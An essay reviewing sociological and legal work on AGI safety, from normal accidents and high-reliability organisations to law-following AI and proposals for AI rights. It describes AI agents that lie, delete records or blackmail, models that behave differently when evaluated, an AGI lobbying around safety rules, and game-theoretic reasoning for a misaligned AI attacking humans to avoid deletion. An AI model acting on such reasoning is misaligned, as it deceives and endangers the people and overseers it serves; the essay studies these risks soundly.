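Suppose the hospital now has three AI agents that read one another's data. As before, the supply agent cuts deliveries of a scarce sedative because nurses have started to ration it. The staffing agent uses sedative deliveries to estimate how many very ill patients each ward has, so it moves two intensive care nurses elsewhere. The admissions agent then classes the ward as quiet and sends it three emergencies. Each agent has done what its designers specified. If the agents update every minute, the ward has too few nurses for its patients before anyone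 notices, whereas a manager who approves staffing changes once a day has a chance to ask why intensive care needs fewer nurses during a sedative shortage.

Bianchi and colleagues recommend this kind of remedy. For a self-driving car connected to a language model, they suggest loosening the coupling by requiring the user to confirm an operation on a screen. In 2023 they judged AI complex but still loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected such connections to become more common, and they have, now that teams of agents pass work to each other. They also wrote that AI was too specialised to pose fatal risks any time soon, which is harder to defend for general-purpose agents.

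Safeguards are also parts of the system, and they add interactions of their own. Spreen's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* opens with a line from Luhmann saying that more control also brings more risk. This matters for plans to have AI systems check one another. Suppose a harmful order has to get past three checkers that each miss one in 100. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful order in a million gets through. But if the checkers are copies of one model, and one harmful order in 1,000 exploits a flaw they share, about one in 1,000 gets through. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that multiply small failure rates, as in the first calculation, and then ignore the risk.

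Reorganising may only replace one problem with another. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide that draws on *Normal Accidents*, argues that centralising an organisation makes it less complex but couples its parts more tightly, while decentralising does the reverse. A single AGI running the whole hospital would avoid the confusion between the three agents, but one mistake could reach every ward at once.

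Perrow thought people should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, and redesign others. Bianchi and colleagues rule out abandoning AI, arguing that hopes for a better future usually involve it. This is a weak reason, since many people also had high hopes for nuclear power.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others responded to Perrow by studying aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids that ran for long periods without a disaster. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises what these "high-reliability organisations" had in common. Their staff study near misses and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. The organisations hire people with varied training so that someone will question the obvious interpretation. A small group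 always knows what the system is doing. Teams practise improvising, and anyone may halt operations.

Dietterich, a computer scientist, concludes that people should not deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot work like this. In 15 trials of face recognition at public events, the South Wales police caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were false. Officers at a control desk could check each alarm, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not. Dietterich therefore doubts that any organisation could safely use the same tool in body cameras.

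He also wants AI systems to watch the human team for complacency or hubris, and to have the power to halt operations when they find it. With an AGI this would be a large concession, because a system allowed to overrule its overseers when it judges them arrogant has power over the people who are supposed to be able to stop it.

The success of these organisations is also weaker evidence than it looks. A plant with a 10% risk of disaster every year would have only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 years safely, so a clean record makes a risk that high unlikely. But with a 1% annual risk, the chance is about 74%. An organisation can therefore look highly reliable while running a risk that nobody should accept if the disaster could kill everyone. A clean record also cannot disprove Perrow's theory, because its defenders can always say that the accident has not happened yet.

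Some accidents fit neither theory. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, discusses a Patriot air-defence computer that tracked missiles less precisely when it ran for too long. Specialists understood the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The problem was the distance between the contractors who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it.

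Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind most famous disasters but failed to act on them for social, political or economic reasons. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's rubber seals were a risk. An organisation can get used to such warnings, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

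They therefore criticise AI safety research for using alignment training, benchmarks and guardrails to improve only the model, when safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, incentives and machines. One of their examples, which resembles the hospital's supply agent, is a real system for finding patients who needed extra care. It used the cost of patients' past treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had received less care for the same conditions, so the system underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

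The criticism is fair but limited, and Shah and colleagues concede much of it in their plan for AGI, where they call governance at least as important as technical work. But Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk from hypothetical future inventions, even though they list limited imagination about what could go wrong among the reasons organisations underestimate danger.

Researchers concerned with catastrophic AI have been more willing to borrow these ideas. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that the principles of high reliability might someday take a quantitative form that applies to powerful AI systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* uses the literature on high reliability to support a code of conduct for researchers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025)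 uses Perrow's work to explain why some risks call for analysis of a whole system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's work to a particular deployment has to show which interactions would cause the trouble.

Reactor safety practices apply only partly to AGI, because a misaligned AGI, unlike a reactor, might look for gaps in the safety procedures and hide its near misses. If it did, an organisation that learned only from the mistakes it could see would misjudge how safe the AGI was.

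### States as a model for superintelligence

Elsner's *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024) argues that superintelligence will most likely be a system of many agents, and that it has a precedent in states, which already combine many different minds to achieve superhuman goals. Many other writers treat superintelligence as unprecedented, and so reason about its behaviour from first principles. The economist Glen Weyl makes a similar claim to Elsner's in Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), where he also counts corporations, democracies and religions as superintelligences.

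Some problems familiar from AI alignment also arise with states. States with very different ideologies all seek revenue, security and their own survival, which looks like instrumental convergence. Citizens also face a principal-agent problem, because it is hard to get someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe or specify what they do. Political thinkers have worked on that problem for centuries.

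Elsner takes two remedies from them. One is the liberal idea of checks and balances. In an AI system, one agent might propose an action, a second approve it and a third audit the result, so that none could act alone. The other comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that a government's power depends on the continued support of the people who carry out its decisions. If soldiers and clerks stop obeying, the ruler has little power left. An artificial system that depended on many parties with their own preferences would face a similar limit.

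Both remedies need parts that can disagree. If a leader needs five officials to carry out an unlawful order, and each independently has a 50% chance of obeying, the chance that all five obey is about 3%. If five copies of one AI model replace them and always decide alike, the chance rises to 50%. Checks and balances among AGIs would therefore require systems with different training, and probably different makers.

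The analogy also weakens if machines make the people in a state unnecessary. Elsner warns that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of decision-makers involved in state actions. Rulers have had to keep some public support because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that AI will gradually erode the influence this need gives people. A forum post, *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy*, goes further, arguing that whoever controls even an *aligned* superintelligence could defeat all opposition, which would end the balance of power on which democracy rests.

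Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection to institutional controls also applies here, since incentives may fail against a party vastly stronger than everyone else. Elsner's proposal is most useful before any system has such an advantage. Even then, the historical record is mixed, because some states with written constitutions have become dictatorships.

Alignment researchers could still learn from sociology. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State*, a forum post, criticizes people who work on AI for imagining the future as a contest between companies, with governments in the background. Some expect the winning company to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. That would mean controlling every government on Earth, and the post asks why governments would allow it.

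### Whose interests?

Marxian critics object to the way alignment researchers frame the problem. Their main target is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter described an out-of-control race to build minds that might replace humanity. The critics reply that identifiable people control the direction and speed of AI development for their own purposes. Governments publish national AI strategies, fund research and restrict chip exports. The critics follow the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that behind industrialisation there are always industrialists. In their view, people since the time of the steam engine have imagined that new machines have a will of their own, and this habit obscures the role of the machines' owners.

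Sociologists also disagree about this among themselves. By the critics' standard, scholars who treat machines as social actors on equal terms with humans are helping to obscure the role of the machines' owners.

In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows (2026) see AI as privately owned infrastructure that public institutions come to depend on, and cite the data company Palantir's contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million. They argue that the language of "AI safety" often makes private control look legitimate, because companies that present themselves as guardians against an existential threat get better access to governments. This is plausible, but they trace ideas shared among investors and writers, and they acknowledge that this method does not show that the ideas caused the outcomes.

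Even the definition of AGI can favour some interests over others, since it involves a judgment about which abilities are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a proposed test that requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. They argue that if large companies alone make such judgments, whose values win will depend on "power divorced from legitimacy". They want more democratic and participatory ways of deciding which machines are worth building.

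The Marxian critics likewise want public participation, including the right to refuse a technology. In 2022, for example, protests in San Francisco stopped a plan to let the police use armed robots. But residents could see what those robots were for, and the city could decide not to use them. Residents would find it much harder to stop a company in another country from training an AGI.

The alignment community's best reply is that owning a machine does not guarantee control over it. Wiener's factory owner had full legal rights over the factory and still went bankrupt. In Anthropic's experiments, models used blackmail in fictional scenarios although no one at the company wanted them to. The problem is political if a system does what its owner wants and other people suffer. But if even the owner cannot control the system, distributing ownership more fairly will not be enough, because a workers'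 cooperative could lose control of an AGI too.

Some writing from the alignment community does address power. *The Alignment Trap*, a forum post, argues that well-aligned AI could help repressive governments by removing the human limitations that have restrained them.

The critics can still answer that releasing a system nobody can reliably control is a political decision. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress much of the safety work on a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8. Engineers could fix that subsystem, but Boeing would still be under pressure to release the next one too early.

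## Could AI agents be designed to obey the law?

Laws restrain companies and governments partly because the people who work for them can refuse an illegal order. If AI agents take over the work, nobody may be left to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that developers design AI agents for high-stakes work to refuse to act illegally, even when the people they work for order them to.

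Many legal scholars used to assume that designing AI agents to obey the law would mean translating a few rules into code. Language models can read statutes in ordinary language, so O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have a general disposition to obey the law instead of a list of coded commands.

### Loyal agents and AI henchmen

Suppose a company that makes infusion pumps has an AI agent write its bid for a contract with the hospital. The sales director tells the agent to promise delivery within two days, although the company's records show that only 60% of orders arrive that fast. The contract would bring a profit of $2 million, and the false promise raises the chance of winning it from 30% to 60%, which adds $600,000 in expected profit. If there is a 5% chance that the lie comes out and costs the company $4 million, its expected cost is only $200,000.

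An agent that serves only the company's interests will tell the lie. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an AI henchman. It obeys most laws most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but breaks a law whenever doing so benefits the company. Legislators could raise the penalty to $20 million, which would bring the expected cost of the lie to $1 million. But if the henchman then deleted enough records to cut the chance of discovery to 1%, the lie would be profitable again. A law-following agent would leave out the promise regardless of the chance of discovery.

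For similar reasons, O'Keefe and colleagues do not want to rely on suing the user or developer afterwards. In one of their scenarios, a criminal gang's AI agent discovers that a 16-year-old in a chat group has made about $100,000 on a cryptocurrency. It threatens to send fake pornographic images of him to everyone he knows, collects $90,000 and passes the money through a service that hides where it went. The boy would struggle to find anyone to sue.

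In their other scenario, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey that order. Suing or prosecuting the government afterwards may achieve little, because officials often have legal immunity and a president can pardon people. AI agents also need not share the fear of prison or disgrace that human officials may still have.

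Scholars who met at Cambridge in 2025 disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private users of AI agents, but few disputed that lawsuits would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human staff (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want anyone who deploys an AI agent, especially for government work, to show beforehand that it follows the law. They give priority to the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law (the law of wrongs such as negligence), and are unsure how much further the duty should extend.

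A president who can order AI agents to kill a rival may also be able to order engineers to retrain the agents that refuse. Designing agents to follow the law would still help, because retraining takes time and needs people who might refuse or reveal the order, but the safeguard would then depend partly on humans again.

Friederich's proposal for symbiosis has a similar aim but relies on the AI's own goals, whereas a law-following agent is limited by laws that a parliament can amend.

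### From a blog post to the Fordham Law Review

The idea is older than today's AI agents. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) argued that people should want robots that are capable and law-abiding, and should tolerate a wide range of values in them. Two dozen experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, which Hanson thought missed the point. Hanson compared the choice to picking a country to retire to, where prices and respect for property matter much more than the inhabitants' values. Once robots far surpassed people, Hanson argued, humans could live off their own property like pensioners, provided the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with humans. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson added that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live peacefully with strangers unlike them.

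One reader replied that if engineers can make robots value obeying the law, they can give robots other good values too. The comparison with retirement also holds only if the robots keep protecting the property of people who are weak and no longer useful to them.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, argued that AI agents might obey the law even if they don't care about humans. Law works when a large group commits itself to defending whoever is attacked. A robot that proposed robbing the humans would risk punishment by all the others. Each robot would also have reason to fear the precedent, since it might belong to the next minority. This protection fails if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined. It is also less reliable if there is an obvious line between humans and machines, because everyone can then guess which side the others will take. The post therefore advised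 against giving the two groups different laws.

Hanson's robots obey because they benefit from the law. O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 1*, a post on the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, proposed building obedience into AI agents. In this sketch, an agent takes clearly legal actions and rejects clearly illegal ones. If it is unsure, it gives the facts to a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer or another AI system. The Counselor estimates what would happen in a fair legal dispute if everyone knew all the relevant facts, and the agent weighs the estimated outcome against the benefit to its principal.

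Suppose the pump company's agent considers making a statement that is literally true but may be misleading, and that is worth $600,000 to the company. If the Counselor estimates a 50% chance that a fair court would impose the $4 million penalty, the expected cost is $2 million and the agent drops the statement. Deleting records would not lower the estimate, because the imagined court knows everything. But if the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $400,000 and the agent makes the statement. So even this agent will sometimes risk breaking the law in unclear cases, unless its designers give legal risk extra weight, as O'Keefe suggested they should.

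One forum reader objected that legislators write laws for the technology of their own time. Applying modern building codes to warp drives would produce nonsense, for example, and no statute settles whether copying a mind into a computer is murder or medical treatment. The reader added that many laws are bad, such as a drug bill that, taken literally, banned almost every chemical. O'Keefe replied that the AI would follow only a chosen set of laws, and that legal uncertainty would give it a reason to hold back while people decided what the law should be. This is a good answer for a rare, momentous step like copying a mind, but it works less well for an AGI that encounters new situations every few minutes.

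The same reader argued that an AI that fully shared human values would follow every good law anyway, so extra laws could only make the AI worse. O'Keefe answered that much alignment research aims only for an AI that does what its principal wants, and such an AI obeys the law only if its principal wants it to. In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe argued that lawless agents would also weaken promises made before AGI exists. For example, if two countries agree not to race to build AGI, each must believe that the other's AI agents will not later help break the agreement.

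Another reader thought an AI that follows the law must be harder to build than one that accepts being switched off, since "accept the off switch" could be one of the laws. That seems right, and it suggests putting such a rule first. But O'Keefe hoped to use laws that people have already written, and ordinary criminal law was written for humans and does not tell anyone to accept being switched off.

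### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe's forum post assumed that human laws would apply to an AI as they would to a person. By 2025, O'Keefe and three co-authors wanted the law to impose duties on AI agents directly. But AI agents currently have no legal duties, because laws impose duties on persons and an AI agent is not legally a person.

O'Keefe and colleagues' solution is a new category, the legal actor, which is anything that has legal duties and whose actions the law treats as its own. A legal actor need not have any rights. Young children already have rights but few duties. Duties without rights are rarer, and the main historical example is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention as a precedent they do not want to copy. They compare an AI agent to a knife that could perceive it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, and they argue that it would be reasonable to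 require such a knife to do so.

A simpler approach would treat an AI agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, argues that this comparison will become harder to make as AI agents become less like people. An agent may be able to copy itself, erase its own memory or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would have to imagine a human doing the same. The comparison also fails for any law written only for AI agents, because no human could break it.

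Some legal systems already have something similar to a legal actor. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points to Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* (entities without legal personality), which include investment funds and estates that heirs have not yet inherited. These entities have their own tax numbers and assets, and can be sued in their own name. The United Kingdom's authorised unit trusts are similar. If an AI agent had this status, a court could take a fine from money set aside for the purpose, and a regulator could require a new review after any major retraining.

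These examples show that the category is workable. But people manage investment funds, and a fine gives them a reason to be careful. A fine on an AI agent would likewise affect whoever put up the money. It would restrain the agent itself only if the agent cared about the money.

The new category also conflicts with the advice in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, which warned that a sharp legal line between machines and humans could make it easier for machines to unite against people. Giving machines duties without rights draws such a line. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether AI agents should one day have rights.

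### Rules, interpretation and structure

Legal alignment is broader than law-following AI. It means using legal rules, methods of interpretation and legal concepts to decide how AI systems should behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this, and the infusion pump bid can illustrate all of them.

The most direct way is to align the agent with legal rules. Fraud, roughly, is knowingly making a false statement of an important fact to get another person to rely on it. The promise of delivery in two days fits that description, so the agent leaves it out. It can still help the company, for instance by giving the true figure of 60% and stressing the pumps' quality.

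Suppose the director then tells the agent to say only true things, and it drafts the sentence "Last week every order arrived within two days". The sentence is true, but there was only one order. The second method is to use legal interpretation to reason about such cases. An agent that reads a rule against false statements literally would allow the sentence. One that interprets the rule by its purpose would reject it, because the rule is meant to protect buyers from deception. An agent that compares the sentence with earlier cases could also reject it, because courts have often treated a half-truth as a misrepresentation. Legal interpretation would also help an agent apply a rule from its developer, such as "be honest".

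Legal concepts can also shape the agent's relations with everyone involved. Under agency law, someone who acts for another must be loyal and stay within the authority they have been given. A sales agent built on that model would keep the company's lowest acceptable price secret from the hospital. It would have no authority to invent delivery dates, and it would tell the director that the two-day promise is false. A contract could also reduce the hospital's need to trust the agent. If the company had to pay $500 for every late pump, promising more than it could deliver would be expensive.

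Kolt and colleagues consider legitimacy the main advantage of law. Company employees now write most of the principles that AI systems learn, while in a democracy laws come from a process the public can watch and influence. Law also has courts to settle disagreements about what a rule means, and moral theories have no equivalent. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, to be used alongside other methods.

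### Knowing the law and obeying it

Most published scores measure how well models understand the law. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time and explained the result properly 79.7% of the time. Language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues says that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher on LegalBench than GPT-3.5. It also cites a study in which models judged negligence much as human jurors do, giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost.

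These results answer the old objection that computers cannot understand laws written in ordinary language, but they do not show that a model will obey those laws. The henchman in the pump company's office, for example, needs to know the law of fraud very well to judge which lies are worth the risk.

Refusal rates are slightly more relevant to whether AI agents could be designed to obey the law. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 refused between 85% and 99% of requests that broke its rules, and complied with between 71% and 85% of acceptable ones. But the rules were OpenAI's own, and many of them concern what a model says rather than what an agent does.

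Anthropic's honeypots come closest to testing whether AI agents obey the law. They give a model a reason to commit acts such as blackmail that would be crimes for a human, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did so. The results show that a model may break even very basic laws, but the scenarios were fictional, and the tests did not measure whether the law affected the model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by offering an agent the same profitable act in two versions, one legal and one illegal, and seeing whether its behaviour changed.

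Hernandez Delgado's main worry is that an agent could pass such a test dishonestly. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, and others in which agents ignored explicit prohibitions and concealed their reasoning. Training might therefore produce what the paper calls "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while someone is watching.

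Suppose an agent always obeys the law when it recognises a test but breaks it in 20% of other tempting situations. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will break the law in 1% of them, and the regulator will approve an agent that does so 20 times as often when tempted in real use.

Hernandez Delgado recommends a benchmark that compares an agent's conduct across contexts, training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's picture of itself, and monitoring after release. These are the alignment community's own tools. The law supplies a standard that people can defend in public, but getting a model to follow it is still a technical alignment problem, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that nobody can yet reliably build law-following agents.

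### The letter and the spirit

Hernandez Delgado also argues that law-following AI faces a dilemma. An agent that follows the letter of the law will look for loopholes, as the pump company's agent did with its sentence about last week. If it follows the spirit of the law instead, it has to judge what the law is for, which requires the moral judgment that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

The dilemma is real but less severe than it looks, because judges routinely interpret laws without asking what would be best overall. They look at the text, earlier cases and what the legislature was trying to achieve. These sources often leave room for disagreement, but much less than a general instruction to do good would. An agent that predicted how a court would rule would not need a complete moral theory.

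Bad laws are harder to deal with. An agent that refuses illegal orders can also refuse some legal ones if its developers give it other values, but the law sometimes *requires* wrongdoing. An agent that obeyed every law in a dictatorship might have to report dissidents to the police. O'Keefe and colleagues base much of their argument on the legitimacy of laws that democracies pass, so it is weak where there is no democracy.

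Even good laws can cause trouble if everyone obeys them perfectly. Participants in the Cambridge workshop noted that people resent perfect enforcement of rules they approve of, such as speed limits. Legislators may also have written some rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively. A law-following agent could break one law while trying to obey another. If it learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman, which could be illegal discrimination.

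### Which country's law?

Suppose the pump company is in Ireland, its agent runs on servers in Virginia and the hospital is in Ontario. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the servers, the developer, the user and the people affected as possible grounds for choosing a country's law. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

It matters which country's law an AI agent must obey, because a company that could choose would pick the law that suited it best. If the applicable law depended on where the servers were, the company could move them. The place where people suffer the harm is harder to manipulate, so it seems a better starting point for fraud and violence. Requiring an agent to obey every country's law at once would often make it too cautious to be useful, and compliance would be impossible whenever one country required what another prohibited.

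### Can a machine intend to deceive?

Many crimes and civil wrongs, such as fraud, depend on what a person knew or intended. Some scholars doubt that an AI system can have intentions.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts cannot read human minds either, and infer intent from what people do. For an AI agent, they suggest evidence such as its instructions, the reasoning it writes down and what interpretability tools find inside it. A court could also presume that an agent knows any information in its input. It would then presume that the pump company's agent knew about the late deliveries if someone had given it the delivery records.

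That presumption would encourage people to keep agents ignorant. The company could give the records to one agent and have another write the bid, so that no single agent both knew the truth and told the lie. Courts already treat a company as knowing what is in its own records, which partly solves this problem, and judges could apply a similar rule to a group of agents working for the same principal. O'Keefe and colleagues care less about whether the agents have minds than about which rule protects people best, which seems the right priority for a court deciding who should pay.

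### Law as a coach

Most of these proposals use law to judge when an AI system has gone too far. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that law should also be used to teach the system. People have had to get others to act on their behalf for centuries, and statutes and court decisions record what they learned. Boeglin thinks AI systems could learn from that record how to be good agents in general.

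Suppose someone tells ChatGPT to reserve a room for May 30, 2027, at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana. A big motor race takes place there that day, so the best available room costs $1,000, while an equally good hotel in nearby Indianapolis is much cheaper. The instruction does not settle which to book. Boeglin divides the alignment problem into four questions and finds legal material on each:

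- **Control:** does the agent have authority to spend the money at all?
- **Orientation:** whom does it serve? A duty of loyalty would stop it choosing a worse room because that room earns OpenAI a higher commission.
- **Divination:** what does the user want? Courts fill gaps in contracts by looking at past dealings and ordinary business practice, and the agent could do the same with earlier bookings.
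- **Ethics:** what may it not do for the user? It may not get a discount by blackmailing the owner of the hotel.

The third is perhaps the most useful, because alignment researchers also struggle to infer what people mean from what they say. But the law may not give an answer. If the user has never booked a hotel before and has not mentioned the race, the agent can't use legal doctrine to determine whether they are a racing fan, so it should ask.

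The law is less helpful for controlling AI agents. It makes human agents loyal partly through pay, reputation and the threat of lawsuits. An AI system can learn from court decisions what a loyal agent would do without having any of the reasons people have to be loyal. Boeglin's approach describes good conduct better than the short lists of virtues that developers have used, but developers still need some other way to make an AI system behave as described.

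### When AI agents use and make the law

All these proposals assume that humans make the law and AI systems obey it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that this division will not last. AI agents that act for a business will be subject to the law in practice, since their actions will either comply with it or not. They will also use the law, for example by signing contracts and, if courts allow, suing a supplier who fails to deliver. And they will help make and enforce it. AI systems can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges.

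Kolt expects mixed results from AI agents that process information faster than any human official. They could strengthen enforcement of the law, but could also undermine institutions that people designed to work at human speed. Kolt thinks humans and AI agents may eventually reshape the legal order together, and hopes that humans will keep the power to direct their own lives.

A serious problem for law-following AI is that it could lawfully get around a law by getting it changed. Companies already lobby against rules they dislike. An AGI whose goals conflicted with a safety rule could draft an amendment, prepare a different argument for each legislator and help sympathetic candidates win elections, all without breaking any law. O'Keefe told the forum's critics that people could change the rules if an AI misjudged what they wanted, but that works only if people still control how the rules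 change.

A country could sensibly ban AI agents from lobbying about the laws that bind them, and let only humans vote in parliament and decide final appeals. But if AI systems drafted thousands of pages of law a day, legislators would need help to understand what they were voting on, and would probably get most of it from other AI systems.

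## Could rights for AI, liability or regulation make AGI safer?

Law-following AI works only if developers can build agents that reliably refuse illegal orders. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask what the law could do if developers fail and an AGI pursues its own goals. They argue that such a system should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Other legal scholars would instead put pressure on developers through lawsuits or regulation.

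### A game between humans and a misaligned AGI

Under present law an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may retrain or delete it with the backing of the police and courts. Companies have good reason to use this power. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. But a system cannot achieve its goals once deleted, so it has a reason to attack first, and to attack more than the company, because governments would take the company's side.

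Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and an AI, in which each can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI attacks by permanently taking away humans' power to interfere. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
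|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are invented. They reflect the assumptions that the winner gets to use the resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is better than being attacked.

If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If it expects humans to ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because a system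 that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Choosing the hardest case is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it means the model is not evidence that conflict is likely.

### Why a right not to be deleted is not enough

The obvious right to give an AI is protection from deletion, though its owner could still make it work for the company nearly all the time. In the model, this right raises the AI's payoff for tolerating exploitation from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then obeys because fighting back would bring it only 1,000, and humans keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000.

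This peace depends on humans treating the AI badly. If they left it alone, the AI could gain 5,000 from a surprise attack. The peace is also fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AI alone, and no right of this kind could produce a peaceful equilibrium. Everything the AI gains from the right is also a loss to humans, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the right once their loss became large.

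### How contracts change the game

A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other would not be enough, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AI attacked and won.

Small contracts are different. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. Without a court, whichever side performed first could be cheated. In the paper's example, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word.

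A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a surprise attack, but an attack ends the game, while trade can go on. After 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001. The whole game now looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

If each side expects the other to trade, trading is now the best choice for both. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue over damage too, because otherwise people could back their offers with threats. Salib and Goldstein would not give it rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve itself, and they take no firm view on political rights. Their case rests entirely on human safety, so it does not depend on whether controlling an AI system could wrong it.

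However, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on how far the players trust each other. Suppose each side will either attack at once or trade throughout, and trade is worth V in total to each. With the paper's payoffs, trading is better only if the chance that the other side will trade is more than 1,000 / (V − 4,000). At 1,667 deals, V is 5,001 and each side would have to be 99.9% sure of the other. The threshold falls to 50% at 2,000 deals, where V is 6,000, and to about 17% if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein are right that large gains from trade favour peace, but unless the two sides are almost certain of each other, the gains have to be well above the level at which mutual trade first becomes worth more than a surprise attack.

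The model also assigns an attacker a total payoff of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if attacking forfeited all its earlier earnings. A real AI could trade for years, keep the proceeds and then attack, so at any moment only the value of future trade restrains it.

That value may be limited, because the model counts a deal in the distant future as worth the same as one today. With enough discounting, no number of deals is enough, though Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general just mean that more deals were needed. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. Suppose the two sides make one deal a day, and discount only because something might end the trade. Peace is then the better choice only if the risk of that is below about 20% a year. An AI that expected people to lose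 interest in it as soon as a better model came out might not be confident that the risk was that low. The condition would be easy to meet if the AI made thousands of such deals a day. Nobody knows how the gains from trading with an AGI would compare with what either side would gain by defeating the other.

### An AI that could simply win

Salib and Goldstein use another calculation to show why even a powerful AI might prefer peace. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning, each side can expect 40% of the resources on average from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%.

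The same reasoning works when the sides are unequal, but the terms get worse for humans. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning, war is worth 79.2% to it, so humans can keep at most 20.8% in any deal it would accept. If the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it has no reason to leave humans anything. The paper concedes that with AIs that powerful, "We are dead either way", with or without rights.

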